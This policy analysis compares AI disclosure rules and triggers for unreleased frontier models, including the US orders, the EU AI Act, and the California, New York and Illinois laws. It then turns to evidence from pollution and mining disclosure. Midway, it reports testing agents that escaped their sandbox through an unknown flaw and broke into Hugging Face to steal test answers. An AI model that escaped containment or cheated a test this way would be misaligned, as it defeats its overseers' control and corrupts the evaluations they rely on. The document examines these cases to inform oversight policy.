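President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies to report any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

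The duty began before training, so it covered models that a company never meant to release. But the order gave the government no power to block a training run. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the department had finished the rule. No federal duty to report large training runs appears to have replaced it, but the three state laws use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

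### The EU's definition of a market

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which needed 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would be above the EU's threshold but far below the American one.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches this threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies book computing time in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious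 incidents. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights.

But the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, or who puts an AI system into service. Two definitions therefore decide whether an unreleased model is covered:

- **Placing on the market** means supplying a model or system in the EU for the first time, in the course of business, even if it is free.
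- **Putting into service** means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, either to someone else or for the company's own use.

The second definition, whose phrase "own use" seems to describe internal deployment, applies only to systems. Under the Act, a model is the trained network, and a system is something people can use, such as a coding assistant built around the model. A developer that gives its European engineers such an assistant has arguably put a system into service. If the assistant uses the developer's own model, the developer should also count as having placed that model on the market, according to the Act's preamble.

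The preamble then makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for outsiders and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The two sentences conflict for the models at issue here, those with systemic risk that are used only internally, and the preamble is not binding.

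The Act also has two exemptions for research. The first covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that only does AI research, but it would have to explain how work on its next commercial product is solely scientific. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that the first exemption is narrow and that the Act probably covers a company's own use. An American company may have a better defence if it runs a system in California for staff in California, because that system is not in service in the EU. No court appears to have settled the matter.

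The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. A company that signs it writes a safety framework for its work as a whole and gives the Commission a detailed report on each model it places on the market. For internal models, the main document is the general framework. The Code also sets deadlines for initial incident reports:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
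- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* interprets the incident rules as applying throughout a model's life, which would include the time before release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

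### California's reports on internal use

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by shifting computation from the main training run to fine-tuning.

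Every such developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report can appear on the day of release, so the requirement creates no waiting period.

Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have further duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

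- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though the law does not define "extensively".

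Every three months, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. This is the closest any US rule now in force comes to requiring disclosure about an unreleased model, but officials receive only the company's summary, without the test results, and cannot independently verify it.

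The summaries may also come late. If a company sends them at the end of March and June and starts using a new model internally on 2 April, officials may not learn about it until 30 June, almost 13 weeks later. By then, the company may have released the model if its internal models are only two months ahead of its public ones. The company can also choose another "reasonable" schedule without the state's agreement.

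SB 53 requires separate reports of critical safety incidents, which it defines as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this.

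Only the last kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 does not require an incident report. The select agent rules, by contrast, require a report of any theft. Changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

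A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies to each violation.

SB 53's penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. Because the law defines size by revenue, it is weakest for a company like Safe Superintelligence that keeps its models to itself. A company that sells nothing and has no high-revenue affiliates could train a model far above the compute threshold and never have to send the state a summary of its internal risks.

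SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Such reports may be the state's best chance of learning about a hidden model from someone other than the company's management.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds, definition of a critical safety incident and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Companies need the state's agreement to use a different schedule for the summaries.

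The most important addition is a register of large developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and the people officials should contact. The register gives the state information but no power of approval, because the Act provides no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. It lists companies rather than models, so it won't show which models a company has trained. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

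New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point prevents a company from postponing the deadline by putting off its determination.

Penalties for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to the privacy association IAPP. The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It therefore does not cover an unreleased model that is kept only on servers in Texas and used only by staff in California.

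Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version of the bill from before final passage, would require large developers to publish frameworks and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and check whether the company had complied, including with its duty to report on internal use. The company would then publish a redacted copy of the audit.

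These audits would partly make up for the lack of independent checks in California and New York. If an auditor finds that a company is using an unreleased model it hasn't assessed, the auditor could report that the company broke its own framework. But auditors would check compliance, not decide whether the model is safe.

The engrossed bill also requires quarterly summaries and a disclosure statement like New York's, and it uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. The start of its 72-hour reporting period depends only on the facts, not on what the company has formally decided. Companies report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Carahsoft (2026), a technology supplier, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It says incident reporting begins when the Act takes effect in January 2027, a year before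 the audits.

### A voluntary federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to create classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The threshold is based on capability, rather than on compute as in the other laws, but developers can't look it up.

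Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The period therefore ends before even a limited release, much like the wait before a drug trial. However, the wait is mandatory for drug sponsors, whereas AI developers face no penalty for not taking part, and those who do could give as little as one day's access. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

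*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government finished the detailed framework on 1 August but showed it only to selected companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and does not appear to have been published by early December.

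Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Companies should reportedly submit models that are nearly ready to launch, by which time their own staff may have used them for weeks. During the review, employees would reportedly have limited access to the model. If so, this would be a rare restriction on internal use, but it would apply only to models that a company plans to release and has chosen to submit. Developers may ask whether a model still in development is covered, but the order does not call for them to submit models they plan to keep internal.

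### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. This applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

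The government did not publish the letter. According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Reuters obtained a copy and reported a concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic described the problem as a minor way around its safeguards that other models shared. The Commerce Department has often used private letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

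Meanwhile, OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a "de facto involuntary licensing" system.

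"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of how the government treated the release of these models in the summer of 2026, though it is an exaggeration in law. The letter restricted access by foreigners, not Americans, and OpenAI received a request that it could have refused. But a company that can't reliably separate foreign users from American ones has to shut out both, and one that refuses a request risks receiving a similar letter. An ordinary licensing system would at least tell applicants what they had to prove and let them appeal.

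The Commerce Department could also send a similar letter about a model that a company uses only internally. Under American export law, giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export, even if the employee never leaves the office, so the letter would stop many of the company's researchers from working with the model. But the department would first have to know that the model existed, and export law does not require developers to report every model they train.

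### Federal bills and state law

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explained in September that no single federal law targets frontier developers, and that none generally requires them to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, including one that would make companies report a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Another, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would let officials demand code and weights, but its penalties would apply only once a company released a model.

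A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Neither this draft nor any other bill overriding the three state acts appears to have passed by early December. The White House has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and has threatened to withhold broadband money from states, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

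Each state law also lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own. The Illinois bill would also require the federal standard to include outside audits. The voluntary framework might not qualify, because it has no known requirement to report incidents.

In the table, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and all penalties are maximums.

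| Rule | Trigger | Content and recipient | Clock | Penalty | Model never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked 2025) | Training or planning to train above 10²⁶ operations | Plans, security and test results, to Commerce Department | Quarterly, in a draft rule | $10,000 and a year in prison | Covered while in force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, for a provider | Notification and incident reports, to European Commission | Two weeks to notify; incidents without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In dispute |
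| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, then release, internal use or an incident | Release report and framework, to public; internal-risk summaries and incidents, to Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months; 15 days for incidents | $1 million per violation | Covered if developer is large; otherwise incidents only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, plus working in New York | As in California, plus ownership statement, to Department of Financial Services | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California, if partly in New York |
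| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California, plus working in Illinois | As in New York, plus yearly audit from 2028, to emergency agency and attorney general | As in New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Covered if developer is large; otherwise incidents only |
| Executive Order 14409 | Planned release of a covered model to partners | Access to the model, for federal government | Up to 30 days before | None | Not covered |
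| Export-control letter (withdrawn) | Giving a foreign national access to two named models | Licence application, to Commerce Department | Before access | $1 million and 20 years in prison | Covered only if a letter names it |

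## Which triggers would have caught three unreleased AI capabilities

At least three times in 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic or OpenAI turned out to have abilities that could do serious harm. Enough of the dates are public to estimate what the government would have learned under each kind of disclosure rule, and when.

### What happened

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had advanced skills useful for cyberattacks and had been available inside the company for at least six weeks, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. That means staff had access by 24 February or earlier.

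On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software, so it had turned off the filters that normally block such requests and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. As far as anyone knows, no person told them to do this. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus similar break-ins by four of its models, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules,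 also mentions a cyber incident at Meta.

The third case became public on 5 December. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. Outsiders don't know when the models found the weaknesses or how soon afterwards the companies told officials.

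### Six triggers applied to the three cases

Suppose that each of these triggers had been law, on its own, since before any of the models existed:

- **Possession:** the developer registers before it holds the weights of a large model.
- **First exposure:** it files before the model's first privileged work, such as writing training code, or its first planned access to outside systems.
- **Start of construction:** it gives notice before the main training run.
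- **Sale:** it files before anyone outside the company gets the model.
- **Compute threshold:** it gives notice within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10²⁶ operations.
- **Capability threshold:** it reports as soon as a test shows that the model has a listed dangerous ability.

The possession and construction triggers also need a minimum size, so that a student's experiment doesn't count. The table uses 10²⁶ operations for them too. The models probably exceeded this, but the companies do not appear to have published the totals. The middle columns show when a report would have been due, if at all.

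| Trigger | Mythos Preview | Hugging Face break-in (unreleased model) | Cryptographic weaknesses | Could the developer have known that a report was due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Before training | Before training | Before training | Yes |
| First exposure | By 24 February, if staff used it for privileged work | Possibly never before the break-in | Before any privileged work; date unknown | Usually |
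| Start of construction | Before training | Before training | Before training | Yes |
| Sale | About 7 April | Not due | Not due by 5 December | Yes |
| Compute threshold | Before or during training | Before or during training | Before or during training | Yes |
| Capability threshold | When a test first showed the hacking ability | Possibly only after the break-in | Only if the list included breaking cryptography | Only after the right test |

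The possession, construction and compute triggers would have produced a report every time, but the reports would have contained little information. Anthropic would have told officials that it planned to train a large general-purpose model and keep it secure, and it would have sent much the same form for a model that turned out to have no dangerous capabilities. Still, officials would have known from the notice whom to ask, and in February they could have asked how the new model scored on hacking tests instead of waiting for Anthropic to bring it up.

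A certificate like the one for select agents would have been a useful addition because it lists the permitted activities. OpenAI would have needed an amendment before testing the models' attacking skills with the filters off.

The first-exposure trigger looked like the best AI equivalent of the drug rule, but it might have missed the Hugging Face break-in entirely. Taking a test doesn't count as privileged work, though evaluating other models does, and OpenAI planned to give its agents no internet access. Unless staff had already used the unreleased model for research, OpenAI would not have had to report until the agents had escaped. Drug law can exempt laboratory work because a drug being tested in animals can't reach people on its own.

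Legislators could fix this by treating any test of a model's attacking skills without its filters as an exposure. The developer would have to describe the sandbox to officials before the test, much as a microbiologist describes containment to a biosafety committee. After the break-in, outside experts wanted to know how hard the sandbox had been to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and how long that took. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to answer the first question before the test.

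The first exposure of Mythos Preview is also partly a guess. Anthropic probably used the model for AI research before release, since CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that companies often do this with new models. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, whatever its use, so their trigger doesn't depend on this guess.

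A rule triggered by sale would have produced a report on Mythos Preview at about the time the public heard of it, but only if supplying selected partners counts as a sale. If only general release counts, the report could have come nine weeks later. The Hugging Face case involved two models. OpenAI might have filed a report on GPT-5.6, which it had begun supplying to partners on 26 June, but not on the other model, which was still unreleased.

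An incident-reporting rule might not have helped either. Arnold and Llerena argue that California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Since nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available. This category also requires an increased catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove from such a limited incident. Nobody can settle these points without the details that a report is supposed to provide.

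### Testing for the danger itself

A capability threshold fits the danger better than the other five triggers. It covers models that can break into a bank's computer systems and exempts those that can't, regardless of size. It also applies whether the ability came from the main training run, later fine-tuning or better tools.

A trigger based on capability tests takes effect late, because a test can't detect an ability until a model has it. Suppose a developer tests its best model every 90 days, and the model is equally likely to cross the threshold on any day in between. On average, the ability will exist for 45 days before a test reveals it. Anthropic is known to have had Mythos Preview for 42 days before announcing it, which is less than that average delay. Monthly tests would cut the average to about 15 days but triple the cost of testing.

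Disclosure rules need triggers besides fixed dates, because a model can improve overnight if engineers give it better tools. Charnock and colleagues' schedule for reporting benchmark scores, which also requires a report at every major internal update, is a sensible starting point. Developers should also have to test a model for dangerous abilities before giving it wider permissions.

The result also depends on how many attempts testers allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts, and the law sets the threshold at a 50% chance of success. With one attempt, the model is far below the threshold. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 100-attempt figure is usually more relevant because a real attacker can keep trying until the money runs out, but a developer that wanted to avoid filing would prefer the single-attempt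 figure.

This is a reason to let the government choose the tests, as the June 2026 executive order does with its classified benchmarks. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on particular questions, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, also objects to the secrecy. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the subjects and the pass mark, as school examiners do.

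Arnold and Llerena also point out that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. A capability threshold therefore needs a separate duty to test, with its own trigger.

The cryptographic weaknesses show a limit that better tests can't fully remove. A test normally needs a known answer, and cryptographers had not yet found these flaws. Testers can ask a model to break old ciphers whose flaws are in textbooks, but those textbooks may have been in its training data. They can also let it look for unknown flaws in real cryptographic systems, which seems to be close to what the companies did, but by the time that test gives a clear result, the dangerous knowledge already exists.

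For this reason, a law also needs a duty to report discoveries that fall outside every threshold. Arnold and Llerena would base incident reports on whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. All three cases would probably have qualified. But "unexpected" is much vaguer than a test score, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could claim it had expected the result. Arnold and Llerena would accept a broad definition only where the report takes little work, and would use narrow ones for more demanding disclosures.

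### Counting operations instead

Compute thresholds are based on the total computation used to train a model, which the developer knows before training and an auditor can easily check against the data centre's records. The choice of test questions can't change this total. But it doesn't measure the model's ability in hacking or cryptography.

A compute threshold also gets less useful with time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) notes that better algorithms may let models trained with less compute match today's best ones. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, when a developer could build it without telling anyone. If legislators lower the threshold to keep up, they will also catch more harmless models. *AI's Frontier Is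 Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, warns that an overly broad definition imposes unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

As in a possession rule, the two kinds of threshold work best together, with training compute determining who must test and the results determining what they must report. A developer then can't avoid reporting by not testing, because the duty to test depends on the amount of compute, which it knows before training. If the law had required testing before internal use, this combination would probably have led to a report on Mythos Preview by late February. The test that went wrong in the Hugging Face break-in was of the kind this combination would have required, so the law would also need to cover the sandbox.

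### A company's own best model

In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute proposed a threshold that moves with each company. A developer would have to disclose any model, at any stage of development, that equals or beats the best it already has on the government's classified cyber benchmarks. The institute gave three options for applying this:

- The agencies could extend the voluntary federal review to undisclosed models.
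- The president could require top companies to give agencies access to these models.
- Companies could report periodically, for example every month, on their best undisclosed models. The reports could cover benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to the models and any weaknesses in their security.

Where possible, the institute prefers that American agencies have access to undisclosed models rather than only know about them. If a foreign government stole such a model and the agencies had never seen it, that government would have better hacking tools than the people defending American infrastructure.

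A moving threshold doesn't go out of date, and it covers a company that has never released anything. It also avoids the loophole in the June export-control letter, which covered only two named Anthropic models. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and was not subject to the controls.

But a company's own record is an odd measure of danger. If its best model scores 30 on a benchmark, a new one that scores 31 would meet the test, while a rival whose best model scores 80 would not have to report one that scores 79. The compulsory option would exclude weak models like the first, because it applies only to models that the benchmarks class, or probably would class, as covered. Missing the model that scores 79 matters less if officials already have the one that scored 80, unless the weaker model has fewer safeguards or some skill that the benchmarks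 don't measure.

"At any stage" also needs a limit. Once a partly trained model outperforms its predecessor, every later snapshot probably will too, and a literal reading would require access to all of them. The agencies could request another snapshot only after the score improves by a set amount.

This trigger would have caught Mythos Preview as soon as a test showed that it was better at hacking than Anthropic's earlier models. It might also have caught OpenAI's unreleased model if someone had run the benchmarks in a stronger sandbox before the July test. The benchmarks may not have measured the skill needed to find the cryptographic weaknesses, but a model that can find new flaws in cryptography would probably also beat its predecessor on other cyber tasks, which would have been enough to set off the trigger. Under the monthly option, at least one report would have been due during the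 six weeks before the Mythos announcement.

### A change in how the research is done

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the group's August blueprint for a federal law, had already described such a duty.

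The blueprint copies the reporting schedule of securities law. Each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter on how much of its AI research it has automated, and would also file within four business days of discovering a material change. The securities-law deadline for reporting cyber incidents, by contrast, does not start at discovery.

The law would cover developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second condition is based on spending rather than revenue, the law could cover a company with nothing to sell.

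The filings would have to show what share of the company's computing goes to autonomous AI work, what share of the output a person examines, and whether supervisors can still keep up with the volume. If AI systems working alone used 20% of a company's research computing in March and 60% in May, after a new model arrived, the company could see the change in its own records without testing for dangerous abilities. A slow rise from 20% to 25% to 30% might never look material, but the quarterly reports would show it.

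The trigger suits its purpose, but that purpose is too narrow to cover all three cases. Mythos Preview would have appeared in the figures for the quarter that ended on 31 March if staff used it for research, though the filing would not necessarily have mentioned hacking. The Hugging Face break-in didn't change how OpenAI did its research, and finding flaws in cryptography is not AI research.

The rest of the blueprint would have to cover those two. It also requires prompt reports of safety incidents, and each developer's published safety framework must state when the company will notify federal authorities about offensive cyber abilities. The developer drafts this capability threshold, subject to minimum federal standards. The blueprint treats internal use as deployment, so a developer couldn't avoid those standards by not releasing a model.

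### The end of training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. He also calls for risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators embedded in each company. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that may grow longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks.

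The waiting period starts when training ends, which is easier to date than when an ability emerged. If Mythos Preview finished training on 24 February, a 60-day wait would have lasted until 25 April, more than two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's 14-day version would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, and during those weeks staff could have used the unannounced model to build the next one.

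The waiting period would not have affected the other two cases. It restricts AI research, but the break-in and the cryptographic discoveries both came out of testing, which is the purpose of the waiting period. An embedded evaluator might have learned of the break-in early, but embedded evaluators are a different part of the plan.

A developer could also try to avoid the wait by never declaring that training has ended, while its researchers use one snapshot after another. A law could prevent this by treating any snapshot used to do research as a finished model. The law would also have to require a filing at the start of the wait, since the government would learn nothing from a delay alone.

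Critics doubt that the wait would slow AI down much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself. Lifland (2026), of the same group, calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement.

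For disclosure, a wait of sixty days would be enough, rather than years. That is twice as long as the FDA has to review an IND, and it would give officials time to read a filing and run their own tests before the model began changing its successor.

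## Whether disclosure without approval power changes conduct

A waiting period gives officials time to read a filing, but many disclosure laws give them no power to act on it, so the company can continue its work without approval. Legislators who pass such a law are betting that someone will react to the report, or that managers will change course because they expect a reaction.

### Who could react

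Suppose a factory has to publish how much solvent escapes from its chimney each year, and it reports 40 tonnes. The law sets no limit, but publishing the figure could still lead the factory to emit less. Customers could switch to a cleaner rival, investors could sell their shares for fear of lawsuits, and neighbours could protest. Officials could use the figure to argue for a legal limit. The managers may never have added up the losses before, and might reduce them just to save money on solvent.

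All of these reactions depend on someone who understands the report and can act on it. A neighbour who doesn't know whether the solvent is poisonous learns little from a report of "40 tonnes", and one who does know may not be able to afford to move. Several of the usual reactions are weak or impossible when the report is about an unreleased AI model.

| Who reacts | What they can do | With an unreleased AI model |
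|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Choose a rival | Nobody is buying the model, though customers could drop the company's other products |
| Investors | Sell, or press the managers | They have a financial reason only if the danger would cost the company money |
| Workers | Object, resign or tell officials | They often know before any report exists |
| Neighbours | Protest or move away | Nobody can say in advance who is at risk |
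| Courts | Award damages or order changes | They need a victim, a broken law or a false promise |
| Officials | Investigate or propose new rules | They need experts and legal powers |
| Managers | Compare themselves with rivals and fix problems | They need rivals to publish comparable figures |

### Factories, mines and gas wells

The best-known example is the American Toxics Release Inventory. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released, but not to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that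 the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. By the mid-1990s, reported releases of the chemicals listed from the start had fallen by nearly half.

The reported figures may be inaccurate because factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the companies' figures with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large falls that companies reported, and the figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially unreliable.

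Reporting thresholds also exaggerated the fall. Suppose a plant must report if it uses at least 10,000 pounds of a solvent in a year. It uses 10,400 pounds and reports that 6,000 escaped. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, 5,700 escape, and it reports nothing. The inventory shows a fall of 6,000 pounds, but the real fall was 300. In *What Do We Really Know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so some of the real reductions probably had nothing to do with publicity.

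Mines provide a better test. Since 2010, American mine owners that file with the SEC have had to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up the records on a government website, so the law only put them where investors would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries by about 13%. Output per worker also fell slightly, which suggests that the companies changed how they worked.

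The main objection is that investors and inspectors might have put more pressure on publicly traded mine owners even without the law. In April 2010, three months before it passed, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine with a publicly traded owner. The fall in citations is still fairly convincing, because government inspectors issue them and a company can't lower the number by filling in a form differently.

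*Internalizing Externalities* (2023), by Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, examines fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground to release oil and gas. At different times, American states began requiring operators to disclose their wells and the chemicals in the fluid. The researchers found that after these rules took effect, concentrations of salts typical of fracking fell in nearby rivers and streams, and operators used fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills. A fall in drilling could not explain all of the improvement, and the researchers found signs that local pressure contributed to it.

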